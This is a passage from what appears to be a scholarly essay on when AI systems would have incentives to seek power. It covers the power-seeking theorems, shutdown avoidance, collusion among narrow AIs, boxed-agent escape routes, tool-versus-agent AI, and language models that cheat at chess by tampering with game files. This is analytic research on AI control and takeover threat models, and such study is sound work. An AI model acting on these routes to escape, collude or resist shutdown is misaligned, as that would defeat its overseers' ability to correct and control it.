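| A goal that makes it worthwhile | Goal-directedness, in part | Concern for outcomes, a long enough horizon, and a rogue option that beats the others | No direct counterpart |

Aguirre's terms fit least well. His term "autonomy" covers human checks as well as the actions available to a system, since two systems with the same available actions differ in autonomy if one has to ask a person before each step. His three properties also do not distinguish an autonomous, general and highly competent system with a small goal from one that is trying to control a country.

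### When knowledge and search are not enough

Drexler extends his point about the translation system to essentially all practical tasks, which he argues either are bounded or can easily be made so. He limits instrumental convergence to goals of indefinite scope and duration. The work behind a service divides into separate tasks: developing the system, asking users what they want, configuring the system, supplying its resources, providing the service, checking the system's quality and upgrading it. Each of these tasks has to finish without undue cost or delay. By the orthogonality thesis, a system of any intelligence could perform any of them, so a world could have vast knowledge and very strong search without any system that would gain from taking over.

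The word "indefinite" makes the limit too narrow, however. A goal of raising a company's profits over the next five years ends at a fixed date, but five years is plenty of time to gain power and use it. Carlsmith's test is better because he asks whether the goal extends past the time the system would need to do this. The answer depends on the system as well as the goal. A system that could take over a data center in an hour could have a reason to do so for an afternoon's work, while a slower system with the same task would not. Drexler could reply that a manager can break a five-year goal into short tasks with strict budgets. This works if each component's score depends only on its own task, but not if the developer rewards all of them for the five-year profit.

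How often systems will meet these conditions is a separate question, but Carlsmith is fairly confident about some of them. He thinks existing AI agents plan, act on their plans, follow them through and care about outcomes, at least weakly. Companies want systems that can run a week-long coding project or a business, which requires all of these traits. He also expects effective planners that are smarter than people to understand how they could gain power, because the same understanding helps them with legitimate work.

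He is less sure about the time horizon, and here his view is closer to Drexler's. He sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. But he expects people to want help with some longer tasks, such as managing a retirement portfolio. An AI could also acquire a long horizon by accident. For example, training it to avoid harm might lead it to care about preventing harm in the distant future. Drexler's bounded tasks would not prevent this, because the tasks developers assign do not necessarily determine what a system learns to value.

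Carlsmith thinks the argument about the incentive prerequisites is much less clear, even for superintelligent agents. He traces the traditional confidence about them to the extreme assumption that one AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI needn't fear failure and can probably find a route that its inhibitions don't rule out, so taking over only has to be slightly better for its goal than the best alternative. In Carlsmith's terms, the employee is nearly certain to succeed and has dozens of ways to get the money, including some that don't involve lying.

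Under that assumption, even a tiny goal can be enough to motivate a catastrophic strategy. Carlsmith cites a variant of the 32-paperclip case in which Bostrom's AI has to make only one paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has succeeded. So the goal-scope premise is easy to satisfy when reach is enormous, unless the goal also penalizes effort or side effects. With less reach, the premise can be much harder to satisfy, because a small gain in certainty about one paperclip isn't worth a serious risk that the operators will notice and shut the system down.

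### When a group meets the conditions

All four premises are about what "a system" knows, can do, selects and gains, but it isn't obvious what counts as one. Suppose a company uses one AI tool to write persuasive messages, another to find flaws in software and a third to move money. A scheduling program assigns them work, and a few employees approve its requests without reading them closely. None of the tools combines broad knowledge with strong optimization, but together they might be able to do what a single agent with both could.

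Bengio and colleagues raise a version of this problem for their own proposal. They say a suitably narrow AI couldn't escape by itself, but narrow agents with complementary skills might collude. If two AIs can reach their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, it is rational for them to cooperate, even if nobody programmed them to. Aguirre suggests building systems from parts that are nowhere near AGI, so that only the whole is both highly general and highly capable, and keeping people in control of it. The objection to the joint-necessity claim is that such a system could also exist without people in control.

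A defender can answer that the group is itself a system with broad knowledge and strong optimization, so the claim still holds. Carlsmith does this for agents made of modular AI parts, applying his analysis to the agent as a whole, but he doesn't count an agent as an AI agent if people are significant parts of it. Drexler also grants that a combination of AI services could implement an agent of the most general kind, though he denies that services would naturally merge into one.

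This answer makes the claim impossible to refute if we wait until after a catastrophe to draw the system's boundary, and then draw it widely enough to include both factors. A defender therefore needs to set a rule for the boundary in advance. One reasonable rule is to count several parts as one system only if information in one part affects which plans another part selects. The company's tools would then form one system if the scheduler used the reports on software flaws to decide whom to message, but not if they merely had the same owner. Even with this rule, we can no longer infer from the claim that a narrow component is harmless, because that also depends on what it connects to.

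A group of agents also finds it harder than a single agent to pursue a strategy. Drexler points out that there is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences, and that fixed programs can't negotiate or adapt to a partner. He expects collusion to be fragile when many actors have different histories and opposed objectives, when one defector can expose the scheme, and when the actors can't see most of what the others do. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and observe each other. Several copies of one model working together for weeks would meet more of those conditions than a varied set of specialists.

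Carlsmith adds conditions that don't apply to a lone AI. All the AIs involved have to be willing to go rogue and able to coordinate, perhaps while people monitor their messages. Each has to gain from the deal, despite sharing power with partners who have different goals, and prefer it to a deal that includes people. He notes that even copies of the same model might not share a goal, since each copy could want power for itself.

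Deliberate collusion also requires broader knowledge than the phrase "narrow agents" suggests. To make a deal, an agent has to know that the other agent exists, what it can do and what it would accept in return. A chess engine can't conspire with a translation program, because its world model doesn't include the program or any situation where help would matter. So either the colluding agents each know something about the world beyond their specialty, or one of them knows enough to direct the rest. In the second case, the director comes close to meeting the knowledge premise on its own, and the specialists mainly add reach and technical skill.

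People can supply knowledge and skills that an AI lacks. Bengio and colleagues expect that a rogue AI without capable robots could still pay individuals or companies to carry out tasks for it. Such an AI wouldn't need to know how to run a chemical plant, only that such plants exist and that someone will run one for money. The knowledge premise therefore requires broad knowledge of who and what is available and how they will respond, which a system could have despite huge gaps in its technical knowledge.

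Another version of the objection requires no plan. Drexler observes that the global economy already pursues all five of Bostrom's instrumental goals, and he compares these tendencies to tropisms, such as a plant's growth toward light. Self-driving cars avoid crashes that would destroy them, and software survives by being useful. Security services protect programs from tampering, competition drives research into better technology and AI, and systems gain resources by selling services or sometimes by fraud. Each tendency comes from local incentives, and nobody directs the overall result. Drexler thinks it can be useful to speak of an economy's "will" but denies that an economy is equivalent to an agent with a will.

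An economy of narrow AI systems might therefore take resources from people little by little, until the loss was irreversible. This disaster would not meet the definition of a catastrophic strategy, because no one would have chosen it as a means to a goal. The joint-necessity claim would still hold, but it wouldn't rule out such a disaster. The example also doesn't show that the disaster could happen without breadth or optimization. The members of an economy collectively know far more than any one of them does, and competition keeps selecting the firms and products that gain the most. An economy has plenty of both factors, but no single part of it combines them to form a plan.

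## How the range of options shapes the incentive to seek power

Whether Carlsmith's employee steals depends on what she wants. People may not know in advance what an AI system will want, but they can still ask how many of its possible goals would favor an option that gives it more control. The simplest version of this count takes a few lines of arithmetic and separates the effect of having many options from the effect of choosing well among them.

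### Counting outcomes

A robot stands at a fork in a corridor. The left door leads to a closet that locks behind the robot for good. The right door leads to a hall with nine rooms, and the robot can pick any one of them and stay there. We don't know the robot's goal, so we give each of the ten final places a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The robot knows all ten rewards and tries to end up in the place with the highest one.

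The chance of an exact tie is zero, so one place is the best. None of the ten is more likely to be the best than any other, so each has a chance of 1/10. The closet is best one time in ten, and some room off the hall is best nine times in ten. With n rooms instead of nine:

P(best outcome lies through the hall) = n/(n + 1)

An optimal robot therefore takes the hall 90% of the time, although its goal says nothing about halls or freedom of choice. A robot that tosses a coin between the two doors takes the hall 50% of the time. If a robot chooses optimally half of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, it takes the hall 70% of the time. For a robot that chooses optimally with probability q, the formula is:

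P(hall) = 1/2 + q · (n − 1)/(2(n + 1))

The term after the plus sign is how much the robot favors the hall. It is zero when q is zero, no matter how many rooms there are, and when n is 1, no matter how well the robot chooses.

| Rooms off the hall | Coin toss between doors | Optimal half of the time | Always optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 9 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
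| 99 | 50% | 74.5% | 99% |

Each extra room matters less than the one before. A robot that acts optimally only half the time never gets past 75%, even with a million rooms.

Choosing optimally here takes little optimization, about 3.3 bits to pick the best of ten equally likely places. A child could do it after looking into each room. The robot favors the hall so strongly because it knows all ten places and can walk to any of them. If it knew about only three of the nine rooms and ignored the rest, it would take the hall 75% of the time. So n counts only the outcomes that the robot both knows about and can reach.

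How often the coin-tossing robot takes the hall also depends on a modeling choice. If it picks at random among the ten places rather than the two doors, and then walks to the place it picked, it takes the hall 90% of the time without preferring anything.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved much more general versions of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), simplified models of an environment. An MDP has a finite set of states, and each action the agent takes in a state leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

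The group treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of it, which they write in capitals, is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect to collect from state s, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent cannot control where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

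Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can either stay put or move to a second state for good, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If it can visit the second state but must come straight back, its POWER is only about 0.58 when γ is close to 1. In the robot's hall, with nine rooms to settle in, its POWER is 9/10. Empowerment also ranks the hall above the closet, but it counts distinguishable outcomes in bits, while POWER measures how well the agent could do by its own standards.

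These figures depend on how we distribute the rewards. If we were sure that the robot wanted to be in the closet, the closet would have the highest POWER. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and produce the family of all versions that swap which states get which rewards. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such family, it is true for at least as many versions as it is false for.

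Suppose that a player of the video game Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry, or with an apple, and that the rewards for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders and a fruit has it in the other four, so survival is the better choice in twice as many orders as death. The same ratio holds for any three different rewards, whether or not they are random.

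Under one of the group's theorems, keeping options open tends to be optimal and to bring more POWER at any discount rate, if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. A copy here means that relabeling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Few realistic environments have this symmetry. Another theorem covers more environments, but only for agents that care about their average reward over the indefinite future (γ = 1). Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of lasting outcomes. If shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, it counts as one lasting outcome among many, so most reward functions favor avoiding it.

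The incentive to seek power also depends on the scope of the agent's goals. An agent with γ = 0 values only the next state, so the rooms beyond the hall would not affect the robot's choice. With independent rewards, it would compare the closet with the hall itself and choose each half of the time.

Optimal agents do not always keep as many options open as they can. For example, an agent might start in a lobby where it can stay as long as it likes, with one-way doors to four other rooms. The lobby has the most POWER because the agent can still reach every place from there. But if all five places are equally likely to be best, one of the other rooms is best four times in five, so the agent usually leaves and gives up its other options. Turner and colleagues likewise describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

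The theorems also do not address people. The group conjectures that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but does not prove it. The group says it does not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER will take power from others.

An optimal policy also contains information about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with n states and m actions, where every way the environment could respond to the actions is equally likely beforehand. They prove that an observer who sees a deterministic optimal policy learns exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment, unless the reward is the same everywhere. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 2,000 bits. We therefore cannot use the theorems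 about optimal policies to predict what strong optimization would do without knowledge, because an optimal policy already fits its environment closely. The agent might still understand nothing, like the program that reads perfect checkers moves from a stored table.

### Whether the agent has to be optimal

No system acts optimally in an environment as complicated as the real world. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure takes settings, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome. It is retargetable from the closet to the hall if a single way of swapping parts of the settings turns any settings that send the robot to the closet into settings that send it to the hall.

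Suppose n swaps each turn settings that lead to the closet into settings that lead to the hall, and no two swaps produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the hall as to the closet. The robot's reward function allows nine such swaps, because we can exchange the closet's reward with that of any of the nine rooms. The ratio is therefore at least nine to one, which again gives 90%.

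Many crude procedures meet the condition. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples has a single setting, a whole number from 1 to 6, and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. Five of the six settings therefore keep him alive, without the procedure comparing outcomes. Picking a final outcome at random also qualifies, even though it ignores the settings. A procedure that always chooses death does not qualify.

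This removes little of the need for strong optimization, because an agent that picks its target arbitrarily must still be able to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Someone who can drive to any address in a city exerts a lot of optimization toward whichever one they pick, even if they pick it by lottery.

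Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items while avoiding traps. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more game screens than one who stays. An agent that could bring about any reachable screen would therefore leave under most reward functions, and so would an agent that picked its final screen at random. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the room, and changing the rewards for items can't make it leave.

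Now suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If the agent gets more reward for a key than for a sword, it can stay in the first room and take the key. If we swap the two rewards, it goes out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that remembers promising places and returns to them, to be even more retargetable because it can discover more of the game. In 2022, they used the same reasoning to explain why training an agent to complete a task was not yet dangerous. Agents at that time couldn't learn the complicated action sequences needed to stay on against their designers' wishes.

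The result therefore weakens the optimization premise without removing it. A system doesn't have to pick the best outcome by its own criterion; quantilizers, for example, pick at random from a set of high-scoring options. But the system still has to be able to reach the outcome it picks, and a takeover is presumably much harder to reach than a room down the hall.

### What counts as one outcome

The count depends on what we treat as a single outcome. Suppose the robot can write one of nine words on the closet wall before it settles there permanently, and its reward may depend on the word. The closet now has nine outcomes, the same number as the hall, and an optimal robot chooses each door half of the time. With 90 words, it chooses the hall only one time in eleven.

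The post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* quotes an objection to the theorems from a forum user called Ofer, who argued that POWER depends on arbitrary choices unless the distribution of rewards is well chosen. One of his examples is a chatbot that works as a salesperson. Suppose each state of the environment is the full text of the conversation so far, including anything the chatbot writes after the customer has closed the window. Then the chatbot can always write any message next, and each sequence of messages leads to a different state. The possible conversations form a tree that branches equally at every point, so with independent rewards every state has the same POWER, and there is no kind of message that most reward functions favor over another.

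Ofer added that we can turn any environment with a fixed set of actions into such a tree by adding a log of everything the agent has done to the state. The log doesn't change what the agent can do in the world, but the general tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. A security camera would have the same effect if its footage were part of the state.

Turner (TurnTrout) answered in *MDPs are not subjective* that a modeler cannot choose the states freely, because the way an agent represents its situation and its actions determines them. The claim that death by the red ghost in Pac-Man corresponds to 5 googolplex different states is a factual claim about the agent, and it is false. If it were true, reward functions could distinguish all those deaths, and optimal players would tend to die immediately. In the discussion with Ofer, Turner accepted that most reward functions over an environment with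 a log produce no tendency to avoid shutdown. But a reward function that ignores the log works as it would without the log, and the goals people want to give their systems are much more structured than random preferences over complete histories.

Ofer's objection seems right as far as counting states goes. Turner's reply adds that we also have to know which differences between outcomes a system's goals respond to. Both were willing to consider giving simple reward functions more weight than complicated ones, which goes beyond counting states and makes a claim about how people build systems.

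Ofer's chatbot also had a specific goal, which was to get as much money as possible from the customer. If some message would lead the customer to start a program that hacks a bank, an optimal chatbot with that goal would write it, or something that works equally well. Turner replied that one reward function doesn't establish a tendency across most of them. That is true, but it offers little reassurance to a company whose chatbot has that goal, because a theorem that finds no general tendency toward power still leaves open what one particular system would do.

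The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same weakness to make the threat look easy to remove. He suggests replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If the robot's closet led to 99 ways of counting sheep, an optimal robot with random rewards would choose the closet about 92% of the time.

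Thorstad argues that both possible responses are awkward. If agents really would flock to Dreamland, developers could solve the problem by telling them about it. If a clever agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force. The second response is more plausible, and it fits Turner's reply to Ofer. An AI system trained to run a warehouse probably gains nothing from any kind of sheep counting, but it may care about many different arrangements of the warehouse. That can give it a reason to avoid shutdown, which we know from its goal rather than from counting states.

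### From possible goals to actual behavior

Thorstad doubts Bostrom's inference that many agents will pursue something because it would help with many goals. An agent may have scruples that outweigh the gain, like Carlsmith's employee. Thorstad argues that an existential catastrophe requires agents to be likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown is a much weaker tendency. He thinks it helps explain how a system already trying to disempower people could keep going, but gives little reason to expect a system to want to disempower them in the first place.

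In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests the thesis by giving an imaginary agent, Sia, random desires. He finds that even with random desires, rationality alone makes her lean toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping her current desires. By Thorstad's account, Gallow also finds that she leans toward keeping her options open, but denies that disempowering humans would necessarily do this, because having fewer agents to deal with would close off some options. These tendencies can also conflict, and when asked about a particular decision, Gallow replied that he had no idea which would be stronger.

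Critics object that Gallow compares complete plans. Any one room off the hall has only an even chance of being better than the closet, so comparing two such plans shows no bias toward the hall. But the best plan starts with the hall nine times in ten, and instrumental convergence depends on claims of this kind, about the steps that good plans share. The objection seems sound as far as it goes, but Gallow thinks critics should focus on how he distributes probability over Sia's desires, and asks which distribution they would use instead. A theorem can't settle that, because the answer depends on where a real system's goals come from.

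Thorstad makes the same point about permutations. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. If the values he gives to the two outcomes were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options wouldn't make that more likely, even though most permutations of his values would then favor a crime. Likewise, he argues, an AI with decent training and some capacity for moral learning may have good values for reasons unrelated to luck.

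Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some versions of a reward function may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one, but they worry that this may be hard. The two positions are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that training has an 80% chance of giving the robot a goal that favors the closet when its owner wants it there, and that its goal is otherwise random. The robot then takes the hall 18% of the time (90% of the remaining 20%). The number of rooms still matters, but only when training fails, and the theorems don't establish how often that happens.

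Turner later conceded in an online exchange that focusing on optimal policies for a reward function had been a serious error. He now thinks the theorems are more informative about goals inside a system that plans. Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that a trained network may not pursue the reward used to train it, so the "random goals" in the theorems should stand for whatever a system learned to value.

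Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a more limited version of the thesis. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and each position gives it access to certain lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that we know almost nothing about its goal. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries expand the range in every direction, as more money might, the agent almost surely prefers that position and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

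Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because a living agent can typically do nothing and get what it would have got by dying. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then the ranking can fail. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking would always predict the agent's choice, because which position gives more power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the rest. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome and is equally happy with the other three should rule out the bad one, which raises its chance of getting something it likes from 5/6 to 1. An agent that likes only one outcome should boost it, because a chance of 1/2 is better than 1/3.

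An agent with almost any goal has reason to seek power if it has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. This doesn't hold if the agent already expects to do very well without that power or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is much less informative if AI agents live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and seeking power closes off things like a quiet private life. Carlsmith's conditions on incentives likewise become easier to satisfy as success becomes more certain.

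Even near-absolute power need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. People and a misaligned AI presumably would not defer to each other this way.

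### When outside power can't affect the score

All of these counts assume that the outcomes behind a door affect the agent's score. Tom Everitt and colleagues published a graphical test of this assumption in 2021. They draw a diagram with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and each relevant variable, and arrows showing which nodes causally influence which others. The agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility.

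An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its expected utility would change when its decision stayed the same but the variable took the value it would have had under some alternative decision. This incentive is possible only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility. When there is such a path, at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive, but a particular agent may not.

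Suppose a program chooses which posts to show someone and scores a point for each click. The posts influence the reader's opinions, which in turn influence the clicks, so the program may score higher by making the reader more extreme and therefore more predictable. The developers could instead score the program on the clicks it would be expected to get given the reader's original opinions. The posts could still change the reader's mind, but those changes would not affect the score, so the program would have no incentive to cause them.

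The test also clarifies the dispute about the chatbot. If its score is the money that reaches the company, a path runs from its messages, through the customer's computer and the bank, to the score. If its score depends only on the words it writes, there is no such path, whatever the customer does with them. The chatbot has the same reach in both cases, but it has an incentive to control the bank only in the first.

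In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter applied this kind of reasoning to a theoretical design for a very capable agent. The agent works inside a sealed room, where it exchanges messages with a human operator who also gives it rewards. Its operation is divided into episodes, and it tries to maximize its reward in the current episode only. If the operator wants to leave, the episode ends before the door opens.

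Influence over the outside world therefore can't increase the agent's reward in the current episode. Its messages might persuade the operator to go out and buy it more computers, but by then the episode is over, and the agent gives no weight to later ones. The agent does have an incentive to influence the operator while they are both in the room, for example by flattering or misleading them to get a better reward.

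Under the design's assumptions, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would in its place, and it can use what it learns about the world to answer the operator's questions. It also searches for the best actions it can find. If the assumptions hold, its lack of incentive to seek outside power comes entirely from its goal scope and the structure of its surroundings. The design therefore supports the goal-scope premise, but it doesn't show whether broad knowledge and strong optimization are both necessary.

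Its assumptions are demanding. The room has to block every influence except the operator, including any signals the agent could send through its own hardware. The agent also has to learn the right model of where its reward comes from, and many models fit the same experience. In one, the reward is whatever the operator enters during the episode. In another, it is the number that a computer outside the room stores afterward. The two models predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with that computer, but an agent that believed the second would have a reason to get out and tamper with it. Cohen and his coauthors therefore penalize models that take a lot of memory to run, assuming that a model that tracks events outside the room takes more. If that assumption is wrong, the agent could have an incentive that isn't in the designers' diagram.

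The design also loses its protection if people relax it to make it more useful. If an operator can come and go during a year-long episode, they can run errands for the agent and return before the reward is final, so the agent can again use the outside world to increase its reward.

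## Whether strong search over a narrow set of actions is enough

Cohen and his coauthors had to put a capable agent in a sealed room to make the outside world irrelevant to its score. A chess engine doesn't need one, because it only chooses chess moves even when it runs on a laptop connected to the internet. Yet it searches the game far better than any person can. Anyone who thinks strong search alone is enough for a catastrophic strategy has to explain why chess engines are harmless, or give an example of a narrow search that is dangerous.

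### Resources on the board

Within the game, engines behave much as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. A chess engine's final goal is to win, and it captures pieces because a player who is a rook ahead usually wins. Programmers of older engines set the values of the pieces by hand, typically counting a pawn as one point, a knight as three and a rook as five. DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules and the result of each game, and it still learned to value pieces by playing against itself. In Go, players compete for territory. DeepMind trained AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, to maximize its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it pursued territory only as a means to winning. When it was ahead, it often gave up a few points of territory to make the win safer.

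This behavior stays on the board because the engine searches only over chess positions. It lists the legal moves, computes the position that follows each one, does the same for the opponent's replies, and continues until its time runs out. It then scores the positions it has reached and picks the move that leads to the best one it can force. If it has to examine six moves in each position, a computer a thousand times as fast would let it look about four moves further ahead, because 6 to the power 4 is about 1,300. Even with unlimited computing power, it would only play perfect chess, because more search helps it choose among the options it represents but doesn't give it new ones.

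Minsky's resource-grabbing chess machine would need knowledge of more than chess, the ability to do more than move pieces, and a goal something like playing perfect chess rather than finding the best move in a given position within three minutes. Ordinary engines lack all three, so we can't tell from them which of these limits keeps them harmless. Some language models have cheated at chess by tampering with the files that record the game, but those models have knowledge of files and tools for changing them. A better test case would be a strong search that can take only a few actions, but whose actions have effects far beyond a game.

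### A search whose only output is an answer

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a system of roughly this kind in 2012 and called it "tool AI". *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quotes his argument. An agent calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only shows the user the result. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought a general AI could work the same way and that there would be no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

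In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that this safety may be an illusion. He imagines a programmer who writes a formal criterion of success and has software search for a solution that meets it. One danger is that the solution meets the criterion in a way nobody wanted. The other, which Bostrom explains in passages quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, comes from the search itself. A powerful search needs a plan for where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing time. If the plan has to make success within the allotted time sufficiently likely, acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt the search would help. Bostrom expects the software to be able to find such plans once its cognitive abilities are high enough.

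Yudkowsky had already answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He notes that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that for harder problems nobody could. Counting the moves in a Rubik's Cube solution is easy, but finding the shortest solution is far harder. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that can solve any position in 20 or fewer. For open-ended problems, Yudkowsky argues, the answer will depend both on the criterion and on which solutions the search algorithm can easily invent, so people who understand the criterion perfectly may still be unable to predict the answer.

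Yudkowsky also claims that a planner would have to do original computer science and write its own programs to solve the cube better than humanity has. If so, strong search on a narrow puzzle would require broad abilities. But in 2019 the program DeepCubeA learned to solve the cube by working backward from the solved position, and it found a shortest solution about 60% of the time. It needed knowledge only of the cube, because its developers had done the computer science. Search on a narrow problem can therefore become much stronger without the system becoming broader, at least when people supply the method.

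Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The system replies that the disease is incurable and the patient will die soon, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky adds that changing the criterion tends to move the problem elsewhere. For instance, a system that rates answers by how good the final outcome is might tell the patient something false because believing it leads to a good result.

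*Tools want to become agents* makes a simpler version of the argument. It claims that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool can give someone is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because the tool is probably the most capable resource they have.

### Where the argument relies on knowledge and a reader

All of these systems have broad knowledge. Yudkowsky lists four components that Karnofsky's tool would need: an understanding of what the user wants, a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a planner, and a way of explaining plans to the user. Only the planner does the searching. To find the suicide plan, the system has to model diseases, costs and what people do when they lose hope. A tool that suggests being turned into an agent has to model itself and what its owner could do with it.

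The search Bostrom describes can find a plan to eliminate people who might interrupt the program only if it represents people and how they interrupt programs. Good chess engines spend longer on difficult positions, but they only divide up the minutes on the clock. Bostrom's phrase "cognitive abilities" covers both searching well and knowing a lot, so his argument doesn't show that better search alone would be enough.

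Most of these examples also need a person to act on the output. The patient has to believe the answer, and the tool's owner has to follow the advice to turn the tool into an agent. Bostrom's self-managing search is the exception, since it may acquire computers before it has given anyone an answer. Karnofsky's distinction between calculating and acting does not hold here, because calculating is itself an action that uses processors, memory and perhaps a network. If the search can start new processes on other machines, its effects are not limited to the answer it displays.

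Developers can make a search depend less on the reader's reaction without weakening it. Grace's notes compare a tool that searches for a plan with one that searches for a message. Suppose plan A would produce 100 paperclips but sounds so awful that nobody would follow it, while plan B would produce 60 and sounds attractive. A search over messages picks B, because describing A produces no paperclips. A search over plans, scored as if people will carry them out, picks A and isn't rewarded for making it sound nice. Drexler's two advisers differ in the same way. Grace warns that the user might still not notice that the instructions would work in a perverse way.

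*Tools versus agents* illustrates the problem with a request to cure all diseases. The superintelligent tool returns a long list of ways to kill everyone, such as engineered plagues and nuclear weapons, followed by ways to lobotomize everyone. The cures might not appear on the list. A user would reject these plans, but could accept a less obvious plan of the same kind. The search would then have chosen a harmful plan because it met the criterion, and the user would have carried it out without knowing it was harmful. Strong search with a limited output is enough to cause this harm if the search also has a broad model of the world and a reader willing to carry out plans they don't fully understand.

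Even Karnofsky's example has a reader of this kind. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that drivers follow the directions, often blindly, which changes the traffic that later directions have to take into account. It also supposes that Google constantly experiments on its users to find out which versions they use most. If so, the software and its users form a loop in which the company tries options, measures usage and keeps what works. The essay suggests that we might call this whole system an agent whose reward is hard to see.

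YouTube's recommender is a better-documented case. Engineers replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which took account of how each recommendation affected later viewing. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the lead author of the paper on the change said in a 2019 talk that it was YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years. She said the system could lead users toward a different state instead of recommending familiar content. It can only choose which videos to show, and it learns about viewers from their behavior on the site. But it can influence a great many people, which makes it a better candidate than a chess engine for a dangerous narrow search.

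### Three cases of selection without understanding

A search needs some way to tell good options from bad ones. Bostrom's software would do this by predicting consequences, which takes a world model. A process can also try the options and keep whichever ones score well. It then needs no model of why they work, and it can find methods its designers never considered.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell built a circuit in this way in 2002. How We Get to Next's *Animals vs Robots* describes how their evolutionary software tried out arrangements of transistors and selected those that produced an oscillating signal. They expected an oscillator, a circuit that generates such a signal itself, but got a radio that picked up a very faint signal from nearby computers and amplified it. The kit of parts had no antenna, but the circuit used the metal tracks of the printed circuit board as one.

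Neither the circuit nor the software that selected it had any representation of computers or radio waves. Limiting a process to a few kinds of action therefore doesn't guarantee that it will use only the means its designers had in mind. But this radio couldn't grow into a catastrophic strategy. If someone had switched off the nearby computers, the signal would have stopped. The circuit could have evolved a way to protect the signal only if some variants affected whether the computers stayed on, and rearranging a few transistors doesn't do that.

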